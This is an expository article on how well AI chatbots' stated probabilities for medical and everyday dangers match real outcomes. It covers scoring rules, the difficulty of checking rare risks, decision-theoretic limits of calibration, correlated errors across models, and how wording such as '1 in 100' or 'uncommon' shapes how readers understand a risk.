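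Tests of earlier models suggest that models' stated confidence in their answers has become more accurate, though the comparison is rough because the tests used different questions. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* used 2,487 questions in the style of US medical licensing exams. The Brier scores for stated confidence ranged from 0.10 for GPT-4o to 0.42 for the much smaller Phi-3-Mini. In *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, the models' ratings of their own certainty were almost unrelated to accuracy, with a correlation of at most 0.124. One of them, Grok, rated its certainty 10 out of 10 on 69.2% of its answers.

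### Probabilities of events

Even if a model's confidence in its answers closely matches how often they are correct, the probabilities it gives for events may still be inaccurate. In *MedJev*, Lee, Sha and colleagues (2026) tested a 9-billion-parameter model they had adapted to medicine. They read its probabilities directly from the tokens for each answer option, so the results don't show what a chatbot would write. On three sets of medical exam questions and diagnostic cases, its expected calibration error (ECE) was between 0.028 and 0.063, about as low as that of the best models in the table or lower.

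The researchers then gave the model hospital records from the first 24 hours of a stay and asked whether the patient would die in hospital. On average, the model put the chance of death at 31.2%, far above the 2.6% of patients who died, and its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.286. It was still very good at identifying which patients were at higher risk, with an AUROC of 0.926.

The problem was that the model's figures didn't account for the hospital's death rate, which isn't in a patient's record. *ViSTA* (2026), which also tested general models on hospital data, gives a related explanation. A slight preference for one answer word can produce an extreme probability because nobody has fitted these models' answer probabilities to clinical outcomes.

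Lee and colleagues largely fixed the miscalibration with a correction that has two adjustable numbers. They fitted it to between 50 and 200 patients whose outcomes they knew, and the expected calibration error (ECE) fell to 0.007. The correction doesn't change how patients rank by estimated risk. A hospital that records its patients' outcomes can use this method, but a person using a chatbot at home has no such records.

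Percentages that a well-known model wrote out itself were also poorly calibrated. Matsumoto, Ishihara and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal GPT-5 for Predicting Poor Functional Outcomes After Intracerebral Hemorrhage*, gave GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 the emergency-room data and brain scans of 175 patients treated at a Japanese hospital for bleeding inside the brain. The models had to state each patient's percentage chance of a poor outcome, meaning anything from moderate disability to death. Such outcomes occurred in 79.4% of the patients.

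GPT-5 ranked the patients as well as a statistical model that Matsumoto and colleagues had trained on 352 earlier patients (both had an AUROC of 0.85), but GPT-5's percentages tended to be too low. Its *scaled Brier score*, which is positive if a model does better than giving every patient the overall rate, was −0.17, compared with 0.13 for GPT-4.1 and 0.23 for the statistical model. That baseline puts GPT-5 at a disadvantage because GPT-5 didn't have the overall rate. There were also so few patients that the uncertainty interval for its score runs from −0.58 to 0.10.

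GPT-5's percentages barely changed when the researchers repeated each request five times. Asking again would have reassured a user about a figure that was too low. One of the GPT models gave a low chance of a poor outcome for a patient who had a large brainstem bleed and whose scan was blurred by movement. The patient died before discharge.

In these two studies, one model overestimated a rare outcome and the other underestimated a common one, so both sets of figures were too close to the middle. If chatbots did the same with headaches, they would tend to overstate the risk of a bleed. But two studies of such different systems are far too little evidence to assume they would.

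Outside medicine, forecasting tests provide many probabilities that can be checked against clear outcomes. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) had four leading models forecast all 104 matches of the tournament, which took place after their training data ended. None had a better Brier score than the betting market. In older results from ForecastBench, a test built on questions about future events, language models also did worse than people. *Foresight Arena* (2026) lists the 2024 Brier scores, where lower is better, as 0.096 for expert forecasters, 0.121 for the general public and 0.136 for the best language model working without the crowd's forecasts. Results on football and world events provide little evidence about how accurately a model estimates the risk of a rare illness.

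Clinical researchers often don't check calibration. According to *CURA* (2026), most studies of risk prediction with clinical language models concentrate on discrimination, meaning how well a model ranks higher-risk patients above lower-risk ones. A review, *Large language models in healthcare*, found that only a minority of studies reported whether confidence matched correctness. A high AUROC, which indicates good ranking, is enough for deciding which patient to see first, but a person assessing their own risk at home needs the probability itself to be accurate.

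### Whether the wording matches the model's own uncertainty

Calibration is how well stated probabilities match what happens. Researchers also check whether a statement matches the model's own uncertainty, and call it *faithful* if it does. If a model names a tension headache in seven of ten sampled answers, "probably a tension headache" is faithful, though it may still be wrong about the patient, while "this is a tension headache" overstates the model's certainty.

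*Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the confidence expressed by reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, matches their internal confidence. The study used seven open models and five sets of questions in mathematics, science, law and other subjects. Another model rated how decisive each step of the working sounded, from 0 to 1. The researchers estimated internal confidence for the same step in three ways: from token probabilities, from the reasoning model's internal activity, and from how often the reasoning model produced a consistent step when it tried again. They defined faithfulness as 1 minus the gap between decisiveness and internal confidence.

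Decisiveness scores for the two main reasoning models generally fell between 0.64 and 0.78. The smaller model, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, answered only 6.3% of the hardest questions correctly, but its reasoning still averaged 0.68.

In a direct comparison, training a small Llama model to reason reduced its faithfulness on graduate-level questions from 0.82 to 0.53. Its decisiveness fell from 0.80 to 0.46 because its written reasoning contained more hesitation and self-correction, but its internal confidence rose slightly, from 0.84 to 0.89. A reader who takes "wait, let me check that" as a sign of real doubt could therefore be mistaken.

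Prompting the models to express uncertainty honestly hardly changed the scores. The three estimates of internal confidence differed, so a model may not have a single level of confidence that its words could match. Most of the models were small, and leading commercial ones could behave differently.

Training models to match their wording to their confidence has worked better. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, sampled ten answers to each of several thousand factual questions and measured how often the other samples agreed with each answer. They then added a matching phrase to each answer, such as "likely" for 55% to 70% agreement and "certain" for more than 90%, and trained the model on the results. On their scale, 0.5 means the wording carries no information about the model's confidence. Three small models started at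 0.52 or 0.53. Asking them to express uncertainty raised the scores to at most 0.59, while the better version of the training raised them to 0.71 to 0.79. In the model they tested for side effects, accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points.

This training teaches a model to report how consistent its answers are, so a model that makes the same mistake about a wild mushroom in every sample will learn to call that answer "certain". "Certain" also covers everything above 90%, so an answer with that label can still have a several percent chance of being wrong, which is a lot if the mushroom might be deadly.

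A model's overconfidence may be harder to correct when it is stated as a number than when it is stated in words. Mazzaccara and colleagues identified 20 internal features that lead Qwen3-4B to express uncertainty, and amplified them in the puzzles where the model had wrongly sounded certain. This corrected 32 of 34 answers in words but only 1 of 241 numerical ratings. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) found that nine models were consistent but poorly calibrated in the words they chose for the simulated probabilities they were given.

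### Why rare dangers are the hardest to check

Suppose the true risk of a bleed is 1% and the chatbot states 0.1%. By the formula above, the error raises the expected Brier score by (0.001 − 0.01)², or 0.000081, from 0.0099 to 0.009981, which is less than 1% worse. But a patient using the 0.5% action threshold from the headache example would stay home instead of going to hospital.

| Stated risk (true risk 1%) | Added to the expected Brier score | Choice at a 0.5% threshold |
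|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.000081 | Stay home |
| 1% | 0 | Go |
| 10% | 0.0081 | Go |

The estimates in the first and last rows are both wrong by a factor of ten. The Brier score penalises the overestimate a hundred times as much, even though only the underestimate changes the decision. A developer who picked the model with the better Brier score would therefore pick the one whose estimate leads this patient to go to bed. Training that rewards a good Brier score has the same weakness, because correcting 0.1% to 1% would hardly increase the reward.

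Expected calibration error (ECE) can miss errors in individual risk estimates because it compares only the averages within each bin. With ten equal-width bins, every risk below 10% falls into the same one. Suppose everyone in a group has a 1% risk of a bleed, and the chatbot tells half of them 0.1% and the other half 1.9%. The average stated risk is 1% and about 1% of the group have a bleed, so the ECE is close to zero.

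A score that compares probabilities by their ratio would help, such as the *logarithmic score*, which penalises a forecast by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. In the same example, stating 0.1% makes the expected penalty about 25% higher, compared with less than 1% for the Brier score. But every score depends on observed outcomes, and rare events provide very few.

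Suppose a chatbot tells n people that their risk is below 1 in 1,000, and none of them comes to harm. If the true risk were p, the chance of seeing no harm in n independent cases would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest risk that is still reasonably compatible with the result is the one that makes this chance 5%. For small p, the solution is p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. It gives a 95% upper bound on the risk:

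| Cases without any event | 95% upper bound on the risk |
|---|---|
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 600 | 0.5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Supporting a claim of "below 1 in 1,000" takes about 3,000 cases with no events, or about 4,700 if one event occurs. A run of 3,000 cases is likely to have no events only if the true risk is well below 1 in 1,000. At exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of at least one event is 95%. The Norwegian study of sudden headaches had 588 patients in total, and the study of GPT-5 had 175.

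It takes fewer cases to show that a risk estimate is far too low than to confirm that it is accurate. If the chatbot states 0.1% and the true risk is 1%, there is a 95% chance of at least one bleed among 300 patients, and the expected number is three. Three bleeds would be strong evidence against the 0.1% figure. Somebody would still have to follow up all 300 patients, including those who stayed home and never saw a doctor.

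Benchmarks of ordinary questions can't show whether a model's probabilities for rare emergencies are accurate. If 20 of 2,000 exam questions concerned rare emergencies and a model got every one of them wrong, its accuracy would fall by at most one percentage point. A correct answer to "which condition causes a sudden, severe headache?" also doesn't show that the model can distinguish a 1% risk from a 0.1% risk. A low expected calibration error (ECE) on such questions is evidence only that the model's stated confidence matches how often its exam answers are right.

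People at home ask chatbots about dangers such as headaches, doubled doses, wild plants and risky journeys, but no published study seems to have compared the percentages chatbots state for these dangers with how often harm followed. The clinical results above come from hospital patients, and even the rarest outcome with a reported rate, death in hospital, occurred in 2.6% of them.

Researchers can avoid following thousands of people by comparing a chatbot's estimates with those of a risk formula already tested on many patients. *Understanding of Preeclampsia Risk Factors in Large Language Models* did something similar for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that involves high blood pressure. It tested eight models on 129 invented cases and measured how closely their risk estimates responded to each risk factor as an established formula's did. On a scale where 1 is full agreement,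 the models scored between 0.59 and 0.81. By design, the test did not measure calibration or patient outcomes. However, comparing the models' percentages directly with the formula's could reveal a tenfold underestimate with a few dozen cases, provided the formula is accurate at such low risks.

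## Why a calibrated estimate can still lead to harm

Even if researchers found that the percentages a chatbot gave people who asked about headaches were perfectly calibrated against what happened to those people, acting on the estimates could still lead to harm.

That conclusion rests on three premises: the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies, the reader accepts each figure as stated, and she takes the precaution whenever the figure exceeds the correct action threshold, C/L. In a recent version of the argument, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) calls calibrated probabilities a prerequisite for sound automated decisions, because an overconfident model in effect shifts the threshold and makes people act too often.

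If all three premises hold, nobody could use the same figures to make better decisions on average. But that is a much weaker guarantee than safety, and each premise can also fail.

### Four systems and one headache

Suppose 1,000 people ask about a severe headache, and 10 of them have a bleed. As before, a trip to hospital counts as a loss of 1 and an untreated bleed as a loss of 200, so the threshold is 0.5%. Everyone believes the risk estimate they get and follows the rule, and going to hospital prevents the whole loss from a bleed. Four imaginary systems give these people different estimates.

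| System | What people are told | Calibrated? | Who goes | Bleeds left at home | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% for everyone | Yes | All 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| B | 8% for 100 people (8 bleeds), 0.22% for 900 (2 bleeds) | Yes | 100 | 2 | 500 |
| C | 3% and 0.1% for the same two groups | No | 100 | 2 | 500 |
| D | 0.3% for everyone | No | Nobody | 10 | 2,000 |

With System A, going is the right choice, since the cost would be 2,000 if everyone stayed home. System B is no better calibrated than A, but decisions based on it cost half as much. The whole saving comes from B's better discrimination, meaning that it separates a small high-risk group from a large low-risk group.

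System B also leaves two people at home with a bleed. They came to harm even though their figure was accurate for their group and they followed the rule correctly. Under the rule, a missed bleed is as bad as 200 hospital trips, so missing two is as bad as 400 trips, which is less than the 900 trips needed to send the other 900 people to hospital. Anyone who finds that trade appalling thinks a missed bleed is worse than 200 trips.

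Whether an error changes what the reader does matters more than its size. Systems C and D are about equally miscalibrated, with average errors of 0.6 and 0.7 percentage points. C reports an 8% risk as 3%, but this does no harm here because both figures are above the threshold. D's error moves everyone's estimate from above the threshold to below it.

But an error that changes one reader's decision may not change another's. Suppose the same 1,000 people considered an untreated bleed 700 times as bad as a trip. Their threshold would then be about 0.14%.

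| System | Total cost if L = 200 | Total cost if L = 700 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| B | 500 | 1,000 |
| C | 500 | 1,500 |
| D | 2,000 | 1,000 |

The ranking of C and D is now reversed. D's estimate of 0.3% is now high enough that everyone goes to hospital, while 900 people stay home because of C's estimate of 0.1%, and two of them have a bleed. A developer who doesn't know what its users have at stake can't tell which errors are harmless. B is at least as good as the others in both columns, which is the best reason to want calibration in a system that many different people use.

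### What calibration guarantees

Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, put this reason into mathematical form. They consider a company that sells predictions to hospitals without knowing how each hospital weighs its losses. They call the predictions *decision calibrated* for a hospital if

average of ℓ(Ŷ, δ(p)) = average of ℓ(Y, δ(p))

Here p is the stated probability, δ(p) is the action the reader takes in response, and ℓ is the loss from a given outcome and action. Y is the real outcome, and Ŷ is a hypothetical one that occurs with exactly the stated probability. The left side is the loss the reader would expect if she believed the stated probabilities, and the right side is the loss she actually incurs.

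With System B, the expected loss is 500 (100 for the trips plus 400 for the bleeds), which matches the actual loss. With System D, people who stay home expect a loss of 1,000 × 0.3% × 200 = 600, but the actual loss is 2,000. Even System C fails this test at L = 200, since its users expect a loss of 280.

If the equality holds for a whole class of losses and the decision rules that suit them, readers know in advance how much loss to expect on average, and none of them could do better by using a rule from that class designed for someone else's losses. Zhao and colleagues point out that a system that gives everyone the overall rate, as System A does, meets this condition. They also warn that a hospital can't use these guarantees to promise any individual patient a low expected loss.

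Researchers tested a correction based on this idea on a system that recognises skin diseases from photographs. Before the correction, a hospital that trusted the predictions would have suffered much larger losses than it expected. After the correction, its expected losses would have almost matched its real ones, but its decisions would have been only slightly better.

Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues (2023), in *U-Calibration*, ask how badly a forecaster can mislead someone whose losses are unknown. They compare the results of following the forecasts with the results of assuming the overall rate every time, as System A does:

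regret = total cost with the forecasts − total cost with the overall rate

The *U-calibration error* is the largest regret possible for any reader whose losses stay within a fixed range. System D's regret is 1,000 for readers with L = 200 and zero for readers with L = 700. System C's regret is −500 for readers with L = 200 and +500 for readers with L = 700.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that regret, the extra loss from trusting the forecasts instead of using the overall rate, is at most four times the total calibration error (the gap between stated and observed frequencies, summed over all cases), with losses scaled to run from −1 to 1. A reader who trusts perfectly calibrated forecasts therefore does at least as well as one who uses only the overall rate.

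Forecasts with a good Brier score can still leave a reader worse off than if she had ignored them. In one counterexample, an event happens in half of all cases, and a forecaster who only ever says 0% or 100% is right 80% of the time. The forecaster's Brier score is 0.20, which is better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. But suppose a needless precaution does a reader 1 unit of harm and a missed event does her 9. If she follows the forecasts in 100 cases, she has 10 missed events and 10 needless precautions, for a total of 100 units. If she ignores them and always takes the precaution, she has 50 needless precautions, for a total of 50 units.

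The bound is much less reassuring for rare, severe harms, because it scales with the worst possible loss. The best models' stated confidence on medical exam questions was off by about six percentage points on average. If a system's headache figures had an error that large, the bound would allow the error to increase the total loss for 1,000 people by as much as 24,000. Since the total loss is only 2,000 when everyone stays home, the bound rules out nothing. Near-calibration usefully protects people from a 1% danger only if the errors are small compared with 1%.

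When people act on a risk estimate, they can change the outcome it predicts. If a chatbot states the chance of dying from a headache and its warnings send people to hospital in time, fewer of them die and the figures look too high. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) shows that a model which is well calibrated both before and after people start using it is useless for making decisions, because using it has changed nothing. It also describes models that harm patients and still look accurate. For example, if a low estimate of survival leads doctors to withhold treatment, the deaths that follow seem to confirm the estimate.

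### Groups hidden in the average

System A's 1% is correct for the 1,000 people as a whole but wrong for both groups among them. This does no harm when a trip costs 1, because everyone goes. If a trip costs 4, the threshold rises to 2%, so everyone given the 1% figure would stay home, including the 100 people whose real risk was 8% and who should have gone.

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) proposes a stricter standard, *multicalibration*, which requires the figures to be calibrated within many groups as well as overall. If the system has data on how fast each person's headache came on, and the two groups differ in this, System A fails the standard and System B may pass.

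The system must have enough information to identify each group, and checking its estimates separately for each one takes far more data. To support a claim of "below 1 in 1,000", a developer would need roughly 3,000 cases from each group it wanted to check, such as older people or pregnant women.

There is little evidence about how chatbots' calibration differs between groups of users. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (Mariya, 2026) tested two small open models on exam questions in both languages. Expected calibration error ranged from 0.242 to 0.486 across the four combinations of model and language. The two sets of questions differed in subject and difficulty, so Mariya doesn't attribute the gaps to language. The figures also measure the calibration of models' confidence in their answers, so they are weak evidence of how well a model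 would estimate the risk of a bleed in Arabic-speaking patients.

### Facts the user leaves out

A system can also miss high-risk people who don't mention what sets them apart. Suppose System B identifies its 100 high-risk people by their sudden pain, but half of them don't mention it. The system now gives an estimate of 8% to only 50 people, four of whom have a bleed. Six of the other 950 people also have a bleed, a rate of 0.63%.

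If the system still gives those 950 people an estimate of 0.22%, they stay home and the total cost rises from 500 to 1,250. If someone recalibrates it to the messages people actually send, the estimate becomes 0.63%, everyone goes, and the cost falls to 1,000. Asking everyone "how quickly did the pain start?" would lower the cost further, back to 500.

*What's Up, Doc?* (2025), a study of real health conversations with chatbots, observes that people leave out such details because they often don't know which ones matter. In the Oxford experiment with volunteers, three models identified the relevant condition in 94.9% of scenarios when given a complete description, but in fewer than 34.5% when the volunteers described the problem themselves. Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues (2026), several of whom work for the company Atman Labs, cite this gap in *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care*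 to argue that chatbots aren't ready to direct patients to care without a clinician.

*Medical errors in large language models revealed using 1,000 synthetic clinical transcripts* (Auger and Scott, 2026) simulated headache consultations with more or less of the history missing. When the history was cut from complete to 20%, the share of cases in which a model answered that it couldn't yet decide rose only from 5.2% to 13.8%. The patients were simulated, so the study doesn't show how people would act on the models' answers.

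*PatientAgentBench* (2026) found a similar weakness in AI systems built to talk to patients. Even weak models reliably escalated obvious emergencies, but in less obvious cases the most common failure was recommending a level of care before asking enough questions.

Asking more questions doesn't always improve a diagnosis. Sivanathan and colleagues report that prompting a model to gather more patient history lowered its diagnostic accuracy by up to 11.3% in one study. But in a randomised study of 13,917 people, systems that conducted a structured interview about symptoms before naming a diagnosis did better than those that let the user lead.

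### The reader's knowledge and the reader's threshold

A user who has left something out shouldn't rely on the figure as given. If her pain peaked within seconds and System A's 1% doesn't account for that, she should treat the figure as too low. But if the figure already accounts for the sudden onset, raising it would count the onset twice. She can't tell from the system's calibration whether the estimate includes the onset.

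*Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023) proves that a person who combines a system's confidence with her own may be unable to find the best decision policy, even if she is perfectly rational and the system is perfectly calibrated. A follow-up, *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026), shows in theory that people can learn the best policy more efficiently when the system's confidence is aligned with their own.

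Real readers don't always take figures at face value either. In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) overstated a well-calibrated system's confidence in experiments with hundreds of participants. Across four tasks, the exaggeration improved people's final answers, as measured by accuracy and confidence. One likely explanation is that people had been giving the system's advice too little weight. The experiments measured judgements and didn't test the problems that would arise from exaggerating a danger to get patients to hospital.

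People who ask a chatbot what to do let it decide how much risk justifies acting. It may estimate the risk well but still set that threshold too high or too low.

Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, tested this by having four open models use the records of 768 women to classify each woman's risk of diabetes as high or low. The prompt stated how bad a missed case was compared with a false alarm, from 20 times as bad to one-twentieth as bad. The worse a missed case is relative to a false alarm, the more readily a model should answer "high".

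Only 2 of the 12 combinations of model and wording responded correctly in both directions. The models' internal activity nevertheless contained enough information to rank the women by risk about as well as standard statistical methods. The models evidently didn't reliably combine this information with the consequences. The largest model tested had 70 billion parameters, and leading chatbots may do better.

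*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports a similar result for questions with known answers. Even when the penalty for a wrong answer was so high that the best policy was usually to decline, the models answered almost every question.

A user who asks "should I go?" usually hasn't said what a trip would cost her. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) includes a test for such cases, in which a model has to recognise that the evidence alone can't settle the decision and name the missing information. In the headache example, that could be whether the user can afford the hospital and how she would get there.

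### Small risks taken many times

The threshold rule considers one decision at a time. Suppose a driver asks every winter morning whether an icy shortcut is safe, and the chatbot correctly replies that the chance of a crash is 1%. If the trips are independent, the chance of at least one crash in n trips is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For 50 trips, this is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%.

Each morning's advice can still be right. If the long way round costs 1 and a crash costs 50, the detour is worth taking only when the risk of a crash is above 2%, so at 1% the shortcut is the better choice every time. But the driver may overlook a precaution that covers the whole winter. Suppose winter tyres cost 10 and would prevent the crash. They save only 0.5 on average on a single trip, so they seem a waste of money each morning. Over 50 trips they save about 20 on average, even if only the first crash counts. A chatbot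 that answers each question separately may never mention the tyres.

A 1% risk per trip becomes a 39% risk over 50 trips only if the risk on each trip is independent of the others. If 1% of people are allergic to a drug and the allergy shows at the first dose, someone who takes 50 doses still has a 1% chance of a reaction. A calibrated estimate of "a 1% risk" can therefore mislead readers badly if it doesn't say whether the risk is per person or per dose, because the chance of harm over 50 doses could be 1% or 39%.

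### One mistake, many users

When a family doctor underestimates the danger of sudden headaches, the mistake affects her own patients. A chatbot's mistake can affect everyone who asks.

Suppose 100 advisers see 1,000 headache patients each, and each adviser has an independent 1% chance of making System D's mistake. On average one adviser makes it, which adds 1,000 to the total loss. If a single chatbot advises all 100,000 patients and has a 1% chance of making the mistake, the average extra loss is also 1,000. But there is now a 1% chance that all 100,000 stay home, including 1,000 with a bleed. The average doesn't show this difference. A shared mistake is also harder for users to notice, because friends who ask the same chatbot may get the same wrong figure.

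Asking a second chatbot is a limited check on the first, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them.

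In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026), GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro stated probabilities for 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro gives as typical for human forecasters. The 0.77 probably overstates how far the models share mistakes, because each model's error on an event is its forecast minus the same outcome. Two forecasters who always said 50% would have perfectly correlated errors even if they shared no mistaken beliefs.

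*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) objects more broadly that any claim of excessive agreement between models depends on how much agreement one should expect, and that some questions are hard for everyone. But the reason two chatbots make the same mistake matters little to a patient who wants a second opinion, because their agreement is still weaker evidence than agreement between two independent advisers.

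One advantage of a shared mistake is that the developer can correct it for everyone at once. With so many users, the developer can also soon collect enough cases to expose a tenfold underestimate.

### When better calibration helps

Correcting System D's 0.3% to 1% would halve its cost, from 2,000 to 1,000. *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (2025) shows that, in general, the average gain from replacing each stated figure with its observed frequency equals the reader's *swap regret*, which is the amount she could have saved by following a rule such as "treat 0.3% as 1%". This average gain is never negative. People with L = 200 would gain nothing from recalibrating System C, while those with L = 700 would gain 500.

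The result assumes that the reader belongs to the population that supplied the frequencies, believes the figures and uses the right threshold for their own losses. The correction must also preserve the system's ability to distinguish higher-risk cases from lower-risk ones. Replacing System C's figures with 8% and 0.22% would help some readers and harm none on average. Replacing both with 1% would also calibrate the system, but would double the cost from 500 to 1,000 for people with L = 200.

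The gain is an average over many decisions, and a patient may face a decision like this only once. The gain also disappears if people misread the figure. If all of System A's users take "1%" to mean "practically never" and stay home, the loss is 2,000, the same as with System D.

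## How words, percentages and frequencies change the risk a reader understands

A reader who takes "1%" to mean "practically never" has misunderstood a correct figure. How often readers make this mistake depends partly on how the chatbot words the risk.

Suppose someone asks about a painkiller that they would take for a year. In that time, 10 in 1,000 people who take it get a bleeding stomach ulcer, compared with 5 in 1,000 similar people who don't. (These figures are invented.) A chatbot could truthfully describe the danger in any of these ways:

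| Wording | How readers tend to understand it |
|---|---|
| "1%" | A small risk |
| "10 in 1,000" | About the same as "1%", or slightly larger |
| "1 in 100" | A larger risk than "1%" |
| "Uncommon" | About 18% |
| "Twice the usual risk" | A large effect |
| "99% get no ulcer" | Less worrying than "1%" |

European drug labels use "uncommon" for risks of up to 1 in 100. Someone who would accept a 5% chance of an ulcer in exchange for a year with less pain should take a drug whose label lists ulcers as "uncommon", but might refuse it if the word makes them think the risk is higher than 5%.

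Most of the evidence behind the table comes from experiments that measured what people believed or felt just after reading about a risk. Far fewer measured what people intended to do or what they actually did.

### Percentages and frequencies

Making Numbers Meaningful is a large review project on presenting health figures to patients and other lay readers. *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues, 2025) found strong evidence that a single risk seems larger and more worrying when written as "1 in 100" than as "1%" or "10 in 1,000". Sixteen of 22 findings showed the effect, a few of them only under some conditions. The "1 in X" format, anecdotes and gain or loss wording were the only techniques for which it found at least moderate evidence of an effect on people's intentions or behaviour.

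Someone who asks about two painkillers in separate conversations might read "1 in 100" for one and "1%" for the other. The first would probably seem more dangerous, although the risks are the same. Two "1 in" risks are also awkward to compare, because a larger denominator means a smaller risk. A companion review, *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1*, found that people calculate better with rates that share a denominator, so "10 in 1,000 with the drug and 5 in 1,000 without" is better than "1 in 100 and 1 in 200".

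The choice between "1%" and "10 in 1,000" seems to matter less. Five of the six findings that Ancker and her colleagues summarise showed no difference in how large the risk seemed. The sixth did, but that study also changed the page layout. *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* reports partly conflicting results. In its experiments, percentages made a risk seem lowest, followed by "x out of 100", "x out of 1,000" and finally "1 in x". Percentages also produced the least variation between readers. Its guidelines suggest giving both a percentage and a frequency with a large denominator.

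Studies of comprehension are also inconclusive. One found that people remembered frequencies slightly better than percentages, and another found the reverse. *Framing the numerical findings of Cochrane plain language summaries*, a trial with 245 participants, found no difference in understanding between the percentage and frequency versions of a medical summary.

### Relative risk and missing groups

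"Twice the usual risk" is a *relative risk*, which is one risk divided by another. For the painkiller, it is 10 in 1,000 divided by 5 in 1,000, or 2. The *absolute difference* is one risk minus the other, which here is 5 in 1,000, or half a percentage point.

A person deciding whether to take a drug that doubles the risk of an ulcer needs to know the absolute increase in risk, because the average harm from taking the drug is that increase multiplied by how bad an ulcer is. If the usual risk were 5 in a million, the drug would add only five ulcers per million people, but "twice the usual risk" would still be true.

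Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2025) found in *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* that relative differences make an effect seem larger than absolute differences do and have more influence on what people intend to do. They rate the evidence about perceptions as strong, although it rests on only two findings. By contrast, people were less concerned about side effects when they read the usual rate and the number of additional cases than when they read two totals. "Five in 1,000 get an ulcer anyway, and the drug adds five more" may therefore sound milder than "5 in 1,000 without the drug and 10 in 1,000 with it".

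Relative figures can also exaggerate benefits. *A Taxonomy of Non-honesty in Public Health Communication* gives the example of breast cancer screening, which can be described as cutting the risk of dying from the disease by 25% or as preventing one death per 1,000 women. Both figures describe the same data, and together they imply a fall from about four deaths per 1,000 women to three. Health information uses the relative form more often. Language models learn from such text and may also favor relative figures, but none of these studies tested whether they do.

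Pictures, like relative risks, can mislead by leaving out the people who stay well. Ten coloured figures shown alone make a risk seem larger than the same ten shown among 990 white figures. The reviews rate the evidence for this effect as strong.

A plain percentage can also leave out the group it describes. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for writers of patient decision aids, criticises the sentence "The chance of developing diabetes is 10%" because it doesn't give the reference class. Its preferred wording is that 10 in 100 people with pre-diabetes develop diabetes every year.

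"A 1% risk of an ulcer" has the same fault and doesn't specify whether the 1% applies to each tablet or to the whole year. The COVID-19 guidelines also advise against the phrase "your risk", because the figure describes a group and relies on limited information about each person in it.

### The chance of staying safe

"99% get no ulcer" gives the same information as "1% get an ulcer", but it draws attention to the people who stay well. Participants in the COVID-19 research preferred to see how many people would survive. They seemed less concerned by the result and may have understood the numbers less well. The guidelines therefore recommend stating the number of deaths first, then restating it once as the number of survivors.

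The Making Numbers Meaningful reviews likewise found that gain and loss wording affects people's perceptions, feelings and choices. But the other Cochrane trial, with 91 participants, found no difference in comprehension, perceived effectiveness of the treatment or readiness to use it. A trial that small could easily miss a moderate effect. In a conversation with a chatbot, gain or loss wording in the user's question can change the model's advice, and the wording of that advice may then affect the user's decision.

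Describing rare dangers by the chance of safety also makes them harder to tell apart. "99% safe" and "99.9% safe" both look close to certain, although the first risk is ten times as large and may call for a precaution that the second doesn't.

### "Rare" and "common"

Drug regulators have tried to make words precise. According to Vanderbilt Health, the European Commission recommends these terms for side effects on drug labels:

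- very rare: at most 0.01% of people
- rare: 0.01% to 0.1%
- uncommon: 0.1% to 1%
- common: 1% to 10%
- very common: above 10%

Readers without the scale understand the words very differently from how it defines them. On average, participants in the studies pooled by *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* put "rare" at 10%, a hundred times the scale's upper limit for that word, and "common" at 58.7%.

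Other professions use different scales. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) studied the scale in US intelligence guidelines, where "very unlikely" means 5% to 20%. A 7% risk is therefore "common" on a European drug label and "very unlikely" in an American intelligence report. A chatbot's training text may include both scales.

The misreadings can affect decisions, at least hypothetical ones. *Words or numbers?*, a meta-analysis on side effects, found that the European terms lead people to overestimate the danger. In seven comparisons with 532 observations, the words also had more influence than numbers on whether people said they would take or continue a drug. The evidence doesn't show how many patients would actually stop treatment.

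*Communicating tailored risk information of cancer treatment side effects* reports an experiment in which people who read only words gave higher and less accurate risk estimates than people who read words with numbers, especially for low probabilities. With words alone, people also estimated personalised risks less accurately than general ones, but adding numbers removed that difference. This could matter for chatbots, which often tailor their answers to details the user has given.

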